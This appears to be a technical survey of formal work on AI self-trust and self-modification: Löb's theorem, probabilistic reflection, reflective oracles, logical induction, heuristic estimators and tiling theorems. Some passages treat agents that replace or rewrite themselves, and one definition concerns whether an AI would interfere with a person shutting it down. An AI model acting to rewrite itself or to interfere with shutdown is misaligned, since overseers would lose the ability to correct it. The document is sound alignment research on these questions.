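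The critic eventually conceded that insisting on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle to appear had been a mistake, but maintained that a further problem remained. Both sides seem to have had a point. If a successor hands over a finished proof, the agent can accept it by a rule, without any general statement about soundness. Weaver's machine does much the same with its assistant. But an agent deciding whether to build a successor does not have the proofs yet. It has to establish in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true, and a rule for accepting proofs as they arrive does not establish this.

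The designers could write a rule for this case as well, permitting the agent to build any successor that follows the same rules it does. The agent would then need no proof that its successor is sound. But the rule would also permit every agent in a sequence to leave pressing the button to the next one. The designers would have to check for themselves that the rule leads to good results.

An agent that cannot prove that its logic is sound lacks a way to state its trust in that logic. This is not distrust in any of the three senses, because the agent has not concluded that its proofs are mistaken, and it still uses them.

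### A box that advises against itself

In another discussion, in 2013, one participant described a machine that does whatever would be best according to the judgements of some box O. If O outputs "don't trust O", the machine has received a verdict against its own reasoning. The participant said that the machine would still act on O's judgements, because its program makes it do so. But it would come to doubt that it would do a good job, and would work to replace itself with something better.

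The other participant thought this description conflated two machines. The first is programmed to do what is best according to O. O's warning lowers this machine's estimate of how well things will go, but that alone gives it no reason to replace O. The second is programmed to do what is best, and consults O because O is the best source it has. When O advises against relying on O, this machine gives O's judgements less weight, and if another source P now looks better, it switches to P at once.

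The first participant replied that a machine that treats O's outputs as evidence needs some other way of forming beliefs to decide how much weight to give them. The difficult case is a machine whose beliefs all come from O. It has no independent way to assess O, but it can use O to work out what would happen if it destroyed itself and substituted a machine that ran on another box, O′. If O's outputs imply that O′ is much more trustworthy, they also imply that the substitution would be a great improvement, and the machine will promptly carry it out.

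The second participant agreed, and added that the machine would be just as eager to keep its body and start using O′. This participant could not imagine thinking "it would be best for me to trust O′, but I can't", though some other kind of mind might think it. The participants had also wondered what it means for such a machine to trust itself. The first offered two tests: whether it accepts the generalisation that its beliefs are true, and whether it would be comfortable gaining influence to use as it saw fit. A machine seeking its own replacement might fail both tests and still act on every judgement O makes.

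The machine distrusts O in one sense but relies on it in another, and that reliance leads it to make the repair. As the second participant's first objection shows, the machine cannot act on a mere warning that O is bad, because it has no other judgement to turn to. It also needs O to identify an alternative and rate it more highly. In Lewis's terms, O has to be modest, and it has to be right that O′ is better.

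Egan and Elga's limit still applies to O if O's judgements are coherent and O knows what they are. But O can favour a replacement without expecting most of its own beliefs to be false. Suppose O has credence 0.7 in each of 100 claims, so it expects 30 to be false. It may also expect O′, which has better sensors, to be wrong about only 5. O cannot say which claims O′ would reject, because it would then reject them too, but it can still coherently want O′ to take over.

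If O is bad enough, its evaluation of O′ is also likely to be wrong, and the machine may replace itself with something worse. Similarly, the navigator under cloud might use her doubtful compass to steer to a port 60 miles away where somebody can repair it. If the compass is 10° off, she will pass about 10 miles from the port and can see its lighthouse, which is visible for 15 miles, but if it is 30° off, she will pass 30 miles away and miss the light.

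## Self-trust in degrees of probability, 2013 to 2022

Löb's theorem stops a consistent reasoner from proving that whatever it proves is true. But people usually believe only that their reasoning is probably sound, and a machine might do the same. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, an online forum post, examines what a reasoner can consistently believe if it is only 99% confident of its own correctness.

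The author imagined a program that could save energy by replacing its deduction engine with a source of random answers. The obvious reason to keep the engine is that its answers are right. In a choice between two boxes, this means that if the engine concludes that box A is better, then it is. By Löb's theorem, the engine can prove this only if it can already prove that box A is better. A reader replied that the program could deduce that random choices would turn out badly. The author answered that preferring the engine's choices would still require knowing that they are right, and suspected that adding the word "probably" would solve the problem.

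To make this precise, the author compared two statements about what a program will believe at some later time about a claim A:

- S1: the program has credence *p* in A.
- S2: the program has credence *p* in A, and A is true.

The program believes itself well calibrated about A if, for every *p*, its credence that it will assign A probability *p* and A is true equals *p* times its credence that it will assign A probability *p*. For example, if it now thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be 80% sure of A tomorrow, it should be 40% sure that it will be 80% sure of A tomorrow and A is true. This causes trouble when *p* is 1, because the program is then certain that if it becomes certain of A, A is true, and the author expected Löb's argument to make it certain of A. The author proposed letting the multiplier be anything from *p* − 0.01 to *p* + 0.01, and asked whether this much doubt would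 be enough to avoid contradiction.

### A sentence about one's own credence

Calibration concerns later credences, but a reasoner can become inconsistent just by knowing its present ones exactly. Suppose it always knows with certainty whether its credence in a claim is below one half. The diagonal lemma, which Gödel used to construct his unprovable sentence, gives a sentence G equivalent to "my credence in G is below one half".

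No credence in G between 0 and 1 is consistent. G states that the reasoner's credence in G is below one half. If that credence is 0.4, the reasoner is certain that G is true, so its credence should be 1. If it is 0.5 or 0.6, the reasoner is certain that G is false, so its credence should be 0.

In the 2013 draft *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed assigning probabilities to sentences. They wanted to get around Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their reasons for disliking the usual responses to the theorem. One is to discuss each language only in a richer one. Another is to treat some sentences as neither true nor false, but this can leave many useful statements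 undefined as well as the paradoxical ones.

Their reflection condition requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

The P outside the quotation marks is the reasoner's actual credence, and the P inside them is a symbol the reasoner uses to talk about its credences. If its credence in rain is 0.7, it has to be certain that this credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on, but it does not have to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

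A reasoner that meets this condition can have a credence in G. That credence cannot be 0.4, because the reasoner would be certain that it was between 0.3 and 0.45, and so would be certain of G. Nor can it be 0.6, because the reasoner would then be certain that G is false. That leaves 0.5. The reasoner is then certain that its credence in G is within a millionth of one half, but has credence 0.5 that it is below one half.

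This is possible because, as with PA\*, the consistent system that proves PA inconsistent, the axioms also hold in structures with extra elements. An ordinary number below one half is below it by some definite amount, but in some of these structures a number can be below one half by less than every ordinary fraction. The reasoner cannot rule out that its credence in G is such a number.

### Why suitable credences exist

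The proof that such credences exist uses a fixed-point theorem. For any coherent assignment of credences Q, let *f*(Q) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement of the form "the credence in φ is between *a* and *b*" that is true of Q. An assignment P meets the reflection condition exactly when it belongs to *f*(P).

A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some assignment Q belongs to its own set *f*(Q) if the sets meet certain conditions. These include that no set is empty and that the average of any two members of a set is also a member. Both hold here. For example, if two assignments give a statement probability 1, so does their average.

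The sets must also not change abruptly as Q changes, so the intervals in the condition exclude their endpoints. Suppose a series of assignments gives some sentence the credences 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, with a limit of 0.5. If 0.5 lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the credences in the series eventually do too, so the limit adds no new requirement. If the condition also covered intervals with their endpoints, the limit would have to assign credence 1 to the claim that its credence in the sentence is between 0 and 0.5 inclusive, although no earlier assignment had to, and G depends on this kind of abrupt change.

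*How to express self-referential probability* follows the second of the usual responses to Tarski's theorem, adapting the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth. For some sentences it gives only a range, so a reasoner might be able to conclude only that its credence is at least 0 and at most 1. This approach does not need numbers that differ by less than any fraction, but it gives little guidance to an agent that has to bet on such a sentence.

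### What the 2013 reasoner cannot believe about itself

The fixed-point theorem shows that suitable credences exist but gives no algorithm for computing them, so an agent would need a computable version to use them.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a reasoner with these credences must give credence 0 to the statement that it is coherent and meets the reflection condition. We can see why by using a sentence H equivalent to "my credence in H is below 1".

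The reasoner's credence in H must be exactly 1. If it were lower, the reflection condition would make the reasoner certain that it was below 1, and therefore certain of H, a contradiction. The reasoner is therefore wrongly certain that its credence in H is below 1, though it allows that the shortfall may be smaller than any positive fraction.

The reasoner can also follow the first half of this argument and work out that any coherent reasoner that meets the condition has credence 1 in H. Since it is certain that its own credence in H is below 1, it is certain that it is incoherent or fails the condition. It can be certain that it is coherent, but then it must be certain that it fails the condition. In fact it is coherent and meets the condition. PA\* is wrong about itself in a similar way.

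This ruled out one plan for building up self-trust. The researchers had hoped a reasoner could give its own reflection condition a small positive credence, suppose the condition was true, and reason from there. But a reasoner cannot reason this way from a statement to which it gives credence 0.

The 2013 condition is not enough for an agent to approve its successors. To do that, the agent must believe, as a general rule, that its later self's credences will be a good guide to the truth. The condition concerns only the agent's present credences, and the agent cannot even believe that it meets the condition.

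In the discussion of the result, one participant suggested a weaker rule that allows a fixed margin of error, much like the 0.01 in the forum post. Others thought a more elaborate version of the liar sentence would defeat any such rule if the margin was small enough, but nobody had checked the proof in detail.

### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails if we replace "I prove p" with "my credence in p is at least 0.9". Let *F* be a contradiction, and suppose the reasoner can prove that its credences in any claim and that claim's negation add up to 1. The reasoner can prove not-*F*, so it can prove that its credence in not-*F* is close to 1 and its credence in *F* is close to 0. It can therefore disprove "my credence in *F* is at least 0.9". A false statement implies anything, so the reasoner can prove "if my credence in *F* is at least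 0.9, then *F*". If Löb's theorem carried over, the reasoner would also prove *F*, which it does not.

The same argument fails for proof. A consistent system cannot prove that it does not prove *F*, because that would prove its own consistency. Armstrong's reasoner can prove that its credence in a contradiction is low, but Gödel's theorem prevents it from also proving the general rule that it is certain of everything it proves. Together, the two would imply that it never proves a contradiction.

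Armstrong also found the step where Löb's proof fails. The proof needs introspection, which here means that if the reasoner's credence in A is at least 0.9, it is nearly certain that its credence is at least 0.9. The 2013 logic guarantees only that it is nearly certain its credence is at least 0.8999, or any other number below 0.9. With exact introspection, the rest of Löb's proof works and a probabilistic version of the theorem holds. The argument about *F* then shows that no consistent reasoner can have exact introspection and also know that its credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.

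Another version may hold for a reasoner that can prove "if my credence in A is above 0, then A". Armstrong did not find this worrying, because a cautious reasoner's credence in almost everything is above 0, so assuming this conditional is close to assuming A outright.

*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem for sentences such as "this sentence is probably true". Löb's theorem answered Henkin's question, which is the corresponding case in arithmetic, but the 2013 reflection condition does not settle the probabilistic case. Let K be equivalent to "my credence in K is above one half". If the reasoner's credence in K is 1, it is certain that this credence is above one half, which is a reason to be certain of K. If its credence is 0, it is certain that K is false. Both credences meet the condition, so a reasoner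 can have this kind of self-trust without evidence, and can equally lack it.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If two programs play and each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) asked what kind of device could predict such programs.

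In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind in one step. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than *p*?" M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

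A liar machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no, and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The oracle can then answer at random, and it must answer no half the time because the machine outputs 1 only when the answer is no.

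The 2013 reasoner handles the liar sentence by being slightly vague about its credence, whereas the oracle is exact except at the boundary, where it answers at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved, again with a fixed-point theorem, that an oracle can follow these rules for every machine at once. Programs that use the oracle to choose the better action in matching pennies will each play heads half the time, which is the equilibrium strategy in game theory.

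No ordinary program can do the oracle's job exactly. But according to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer and will eventually settle on the right one. It may never be possible to tell that the program has settled.

Kusum uses such an oracle to study Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that forecasts the next bit in a sequence by averaging over a huge class of hypotheses, with more weight on those that have short descriptions. The ordinary predictor cannot compute its own forecasts exactly, even with a fixed oracle that gives definite answers. With a reflective oracle, the predictor can belong to the class of hypotheses it averages over, and so can any hypothesis built by modifying its forecasts.

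This limits how much anyone can gain by correcting the predictor. Suppose that, like the doctor's night-time diagnoses, the predictor's 90% forecasts came true only 70% of the time. Suppose also that we measure accuracy with a logarithmic score, under which halving the probability given to the actual outcome loses one bit. Lowering those forecasts to 70% would gain about 0.22 bits each, on average. But the corrected forecasts are also one of the predictor's hypotheses. If the correction takes 20 bits to describe, it can gain only about 20 bits in total, plus a fixed constant, however long the sequence is. Ignoring the constant, the predictor could make about 90 such forecasts before it had to correct the fault.

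Other researchers use reflective oracles to study agents that have to predict one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all the players access to one oracle, which prevents an endless regress of players reasoning about each other's reasoning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so have to be uncertain about themselves.

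### A market in mathematical statements

A reasoner without an oracle has to work out what its beliefs imply, and ordinary probability theory makes no allowance for this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, in the logician's sense that the first statement cannot be true without the second. A coherent reasoner therefore has to be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, which is far too confident before anyone has calculated the digit.

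*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners that need time to think. In its setup, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 every day for each mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic.

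A trader is a program that calculates each day how many shares to buy or sell at the posted prices, in order to profit from the reasoner's mistakes. It is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Many sentences may never be proved or disproved. To value shares in them, the definition uses every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the published theorems true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses under these labellings never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit.

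Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the theorem is proved on day 100. A trader who buys one share every day can never be down more than $50. From day 100 onwards, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents each day forever, which means the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. At least one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least $10. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner has to learn how sentences relate to one another as well as which ones are theorems.

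Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the standard. The main difficulty is that the algorithm has to take account of trades when it sets prices, and the trades depend on those prices. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys χ at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price makes money whatever the price is. The definition therefore requires trades to vary smoothly with the price. If a trader buys ten shares at 40 cents and sells ten at 60 cents, there is some price in between at which it does neither.

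The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader, including more of them each day and giving each a budget. A fixed-point theorem shows that there are prices at which this combined trader cannot profit, and the algorithm searches for good approximations of those prices. At the approximate prices, the combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, or at most $1 in total.

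Many of the inductor's good properties follow from its having no exploitable mistakes. For example, its credence in any sentence eventually settles. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and repeat forever. The credences it settles on are also coherent. Before its credences settle, the inductor finds patterns it cannot yet prove. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, it comes to give about 10% credence to the claim that a particular digit far into π is 7.

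### What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor is a computer program, so arithmetic can express claims about its credences, and it can assign credences to those claims. The theorems about these self-referential credences apply to lists of claims, one for each day, that an efficient program can write out.

Suppose the inductor's credence in the claim for day *n* is between 0.6 and 0.8 on that day. Its credence that the first credence is in this range approaches 1 as *n* grows. If the first credence is outside the range, the second approaches 0. The theorem allows error near the endpoints, but the margin shrinks to zero over time. So the inductor comes to know its own credences approximately, much as the 2013 condition required.

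The inductor handles liar sentences in a similar way. Let the sentence for day *n* be "my credence in this sentence on day *n* is below 80%". The inductor's credence in these sentences approaches 80%, and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being asked by a friend with a brain scanner how likely you are to be less than 80% sure of this claim at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become confident that you will be, you should expect the claim to be false, and if you become confident that you won't be, you should expect it to be true. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side the scanner will show.

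The inductor also comes to trust the system whose theorems it receives. Let *f* be any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows. If the system is consistent, the inductor's credence on day *n* that no proof of *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction in the system approaches 1 as *n* grows. Peano arithmetic can prove each statement of this kind, but only with long proofs, and the inductor becomes confident without waiting for them. It comes to trust stronger consistent systems, such as set theory, in the same way.

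A program that treated every system as consistent until somebody found a contradiction would also pass these tests, but it would fail another test that the inductor passes. If an efficient program lists inconsistent systems, the inductor comes to assign a high probability to their being inconsistent, even if the shortest contradictions are too long to have been found yet.

The inductor's credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length settles somewhere between 0 and 1, never reaching certainty. The published theorems do not exclude the structures with extra elements in which PA\* is true, so the inductor continues to give them some credence. The theorem does not specify how much, so the inductor's credence in consistency is not guaranteed to reach 99%.

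### Trust in its later credences

Trusting Peano arithmetic is not enough for the inductor to trust its own judgement. It must also trust the credences it will have later, and it does so in two respects.

A logical inductor's credence in a claim today approaches the average of the credences it expects to have on a later day, a property close to van Fraassen's Reflection principle. If it priced a claim at 30 cents today while correctly expecting an average price of 60 cents next week, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then.

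The self-trust theorem goes further, because it covers cases in which the inductor learns what it will later believe. It states that

E*ₙ*[true(φ) × above(*p*)] ≳ *p* × E*ₙ*[above(*p*)]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ | The claim under consideration on day *n* |
| E*ₙ* | The value that the inductor expects on day *n* |
| true(φ) | 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false |
| *p* | Any chosen threshold, such as 0.95 |
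| above(*p*) | 1 if the inductor's credence in φ on a chosen later day is clearly above *p*, 0 if it is not above *p*, and something in between if it is only just above |
| ≳ | The left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows |

Suppose the inductor now assigns a 20% probability to being more than 95% sure of φ next month. The right side is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so the theorem requires it to assign a probability of at least about 0.19 to φ being true and its being that sure next month. Its current credence in φ, given that it will be that sure, is therefore at least about 95%, even if its current credence in φ without that condition is low.

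The forum post defined calibration in these terms. The left side is the credence in S2, that the reasoner will believe φ and be right, and the right side is *p* times the credence in S1, that it will believe φ. The theorem uses "more than *p*" where the post had "exactly *p*", so it gives only a minimum. Applying it to the negation of φ gives a maximum for when the inductor will think φ unlikely. When *p* is 1, the theorem has no content, because no credence is above 1. The inductor therefore never has to accept the statement that led the forum post's program into Löb's argument.

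It is essential that above(*p*) changes gradually. Let φ be the liar sentence "next month my credence in φ will be below one half". If the inductor supposes that its credence will be one half or more, it can already work out that φ is false. A version of the theorem with a sharp cut-off at one half would still require it to be at least 50% sure of φ on that supposition. But if it learns only that its credence will be very close to one half, it cannot tell which side it will be on, and about 50% is reasonable. The inductor therefore trusts its later self about ordinary claims, but can still see that it will give wrong answers to some paradoxical ones.

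The theorem applies to the credences that the inductor's algorithm will produce, and does not cover a fault in the computer or a change to the code. A logical inductor in Ulysses's position would therefore have no guarantee that it should trust the machine's output. The algorithm also does not choose actions, so an agent that acts on these credences needs further rules.

### What holds only in the limit

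All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. For example, the inductor's expectations about a given list of claims will eventually be calibrated to within 0.01 and stay that way, but the theorems give no useful estimate of how many days this takes.

A logical inductor may not come to trust itself until very late. If we change its prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor, so it could spend its first billion days almost certain that every credence it will ever have is wrong. A trader might make a large profit from this, but the profit would be finite, and the definition rules out only unlimited gains.

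For the same reason, the theorems guarantee nothing about a single claim on a particular day. The inductor learns to judge its own credences from many similar cases. Early on, it can also be badly incoherent, so Egan and Elga's limit on self-criticism need not apply yet.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarise the result by saying that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This fairly describes where an inductor ends up, but not any stage that a real computer is sure to reach. In their longer 2016 paper, they acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and call their account of reasoning "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

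### Estimates that improve with argument

A logical inductor trusts a pattern because traders who bet on it have done well. Mathematicians often rely on something quicker, an argument that falls short of proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for rules a program could follow to judge such arguments.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About one in nine whole numbers near 10,000 is prime. If *x* being prime is independent of *x* + 2 being prime, both should be prime about once in 85 cases, which gives roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. Nobody has proved this independence, but one assumes it by default until someone finds a connection. For example, any prime *x* above 2 is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Adjusting for this and for smaller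 effects raises the estimate by about 30%.

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and produces a best guess. They list six properties it should have. Its estimates should add up correctly, give the right value for a known number, respect proofs, and stay the same when someone repeats an argument or offers an irrelevant one. The estimator should also treat quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

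These requirements rule out some natural methods, such as taking the midpoint of whatever range the arguments prove. Suppose nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no questions. Each of the four possible combinations of answers has a probability provably between 0 and 1, so the method gives each a probability of one half, and the four probabilities add to 2 instead of 1. In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator that had all six properties.

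An estimator with these properties would endorse its own estimates in a limited way. Suppose it estimates a quantity at 40 and then sees a record of its calculation, which lets it prove that its estimate was 40. If the record is irrelevant to the quantity itself, the estimator still estimates the quantity at 40, so it estimates its own error at zero. This is no more impressive than a coherent reasoner's agreement with its own credences, and a poor estimator could pass the same test.

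In a 2024 sequel, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues argued for the stronger principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In particular, its present estimate should equal its best guess at what it would estimate after seeing more arguments. A logical inductor similarly agrees with the credences it expects to have later, but only in the limit, while this principle would apply from the start. The sequel leaves open how to build an estimator that meets this standard and also gives sensible answers.

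Even such an estimator could be badly wrong. Its estimate of how often *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime will at first be the same as its estimate for twin primes. It has no reason to expect the estimate for *x* and *x* + 1 to fall until someone points out that one of the two numbers is always even.

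## When an agent has no wish to modify itself: results from 2016 to 2026

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 report needed a proof that everything a successor did would be safe. An agent that reasons with probabilities can use an easier test. It has no reason to change its successor if it doesn't expect any available change to be an improvement.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another, relative to a list of possible changes to the other, if the first would not prefer to make any of them. A design tiles if agents with that design trust their own later selves. The definition also applies between people and machines. A person trusts an AI system if she has no reason to wish that it worked differently, and an AI system trusts the person who is about to shut it down if it would not prefer to interfere.

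An agent can trust something in this sense and still have a low opinion of it. The navigator under a cloudy sky may think her compass is poor but leave it as it is, because she has no better one and doesn't know which way to adjust it.

Many designs still fail the test. In a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent refuses, since paying gains it nothing. But before the toss, it expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 by being an agent that pays, so it would like to rewrite itself into one.

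A useful theorem about trust should also cover agents that cannot foresee what their successors will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains that standard decision theory has trouble with this principle because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its later self will act rationally, it can work out exactly what that self will do, so it never has to rely on a judgement it cannot reproduce. Demski makes a similar point about reflective oracles in *Seeking Collaborators*, a post from late 2024. An agent with such an oracle can look up its own later choices, which makes its later self easy to trust.

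### Trusting oneself for a fixed number of days

Sam Eisenstat proved an early result about an agent that bases its choices on a logical inductor. Each day the agent takes whichever of two actions it expects to lead to more utility. Utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of actions, but later actions matter less and less, so the theorem rescales the stakes each day to keep them from shrinking to zero.

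Suppose the agent could let a rival program choose its actions for the next three days. Handing over control for two days or for three makes no difference until the third day, when either the agent or the rival chooses. The agent expects its later self to pick whatever looks best at that point, so it expects the rival's choice to be no better. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an inductor's present expectations approach the ones it expects to have later, so the agent already agrees with its later self about this. The third day of the rival's control therefore adds nothing, and the same argument applies to the second day, the first, and any fixed number of days. As time passes, the gain the agent expects from handing over control shrinks to zero or becomes negative.

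The proof assumes that the agent comes to expect as much from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action that looks best, even after days when the rival was in charge. An unfriendly environment can make this false. Suppose the environment predicts the agent's action each day and gives it 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent learns to expect 0 from whatever it chooses. But it can't tell in advance which action that will be, so it expects 0.5 from each individual action. If the environment would keep predicting the original agent's action after a change, the agent has a good reason to hand over control.

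The theorem is difficult to extend for three reasons. The rival has to be simple enough for the agent to calculate its actions in advance, so the rival cannot respond to what it observes or consult the inductor's future credences. This excludes any successor about as capable as the agent. The agent also needs a complete record of its past actions. If by Friday it has forgotten that the rival was in charge on Monday, it will assume that it acted as usual that day, and its opinions will be about a past that did not happen. Lastly, the agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes, and it may never have tried anything like the rewrite it is considering.

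The restriction to a fixed number of days is also hard to remove. Suppose a swimmer believes that anyone who keeps swimming will reach a distant island. She may still stay on the beach if she is not sure that she will keep swimming. If she is 99.9% sure of making each of 1,000 strokes, and the strokes are independent, she is only about 37% sure of making them all. Similarly, the inductor's trust in its later choices becomes exact only in the limit, so if the number of steps keeps growing, its remaining doubts may never become small enough for it to trust the whole sequence.

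### Choosing a whole policy at once

Demski and colleagues set out to prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They describe an agent by its policy, a list of what it would do in response to each possible observation. Observations include the agent's memories. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation.

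Suppose a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron on Monday so that it will turn left at a junction on Tuesday. It could get the same outward result by pretending to solder and then choosing to turn left. The paper's "effective policy" replaces each self-modification with such a pretence and specifies the responses that the modification would have forced.

| Observation | Policy with self-modification | Effective policy |
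|---|---|---|
| Monday, at the workbench | Rewire itself to turn left on Tuesday | Pretend to rewire itself |
| Tuesday, at the junction | Turn right (the rewiring overrides this) | Turn left |

The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent judges its options by the beliefs it started with, even after it learns more. In the coin puzzle, it pays the $10 when the coin lands heads, because a policy of paying is worth $45 by its original beliefs.

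The theory has two versions, which give different results in a game with two buttons. Someone offers an agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of what it pressed, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. The agent knows from the start that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once presses green twice. An agent that decides one action at a time has to guess what it does in the other round. If it is 90% sure that it presses red in that round, it expects $4.50 from red and $1 from green, so it presses red. It makes this mistake whenever it is more than two-thirds sure of pressing red in the other round. If the two rounds looked the same to the agent, a single decision would cover both, and it would press green.

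The first theorem is about agents that choose a whole policy at once. It assumes Policy Fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Without some assumption of this kind, an agent could have a reason to modify itself, such as a prize for doing so.

Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that includes none, and by Policy Fairness the two have exactly the same value. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

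The theorem allows ties, so the agent might still modify itself when it has nothing to gain or lose. The theorem also does not require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. Suppose the robot is wrongly certain that its charger is to the left of the junction. It adopts a policy of turning left, and no modification looks better to it. In this respect the robot resembles Lewis's immodest methods.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for a different reason. The agent settles every response in one calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision. No real agent could prepare for every possible observation, and a powerful one would have to think about new situations as they arose.

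### Deciding one action at a time

An agent that decides one action at a time is uncertain about its other choices, so it does have to rely on them. It can also fall into the trap with the buttons. If it expects to press red in the other round, it would gain by modifying itself to press green in both rounds.

Demski and colleagues first assume what they call Policy Coordination, which excludes such traps. If some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, considered separately, must look at least as good to the agent as the action it actually takes. The button game violates this condition because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but changing only one press to green looks worse.

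Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness together imply that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose the robot thinks rewiring itself on Monday is better than anything else it could do that day. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, pretending to rewire itself must then look at least as good as really doing it, which contradicts the supposition.

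Demski and colleagues object that this theorem hardly explains self-trust, because the agent's trust in itself rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They wanted the agent to reach that belief by thinking about how it makes decisions.

### Faith in a choice one has not yet made

Their third theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about what the agent believes about its own decision rule. It also limits what a self-modification can do. Each one changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force a further self-modification. For the robot, the proof goes as follows:

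1. Rewiring itself to turn left on Tuesday is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then turning left. The paper calls this assumption Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. Pretending and then turning left is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for Monday and one for Tuesday, where the Monday action is not a self-modification.
3. The robot may not know what the best pair is. But it expects to do at least as well by taking the best Monday action and then, on Tuesday, doing whatever it calculates to be the Tuesday half of the best pair. This is Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value).
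4. The robot is certain that the Tuesday half of the best pair is also the action that looks best when it considers Tuesday separately. This is Action Coordination.
5. The robot is certain that it will take the action that looks best on Tuesday, because that is its decision rule. It can therefore leave Tuesday out of the comparison, and the plan in step 3 is worth the same as just taking the best Monday action.

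So rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday. The robot doesn't need to know which way it will turn on Tuesday, only the rule by which it will decide. The theorem is therefore consistent with the Vingean principle, at least on this point.

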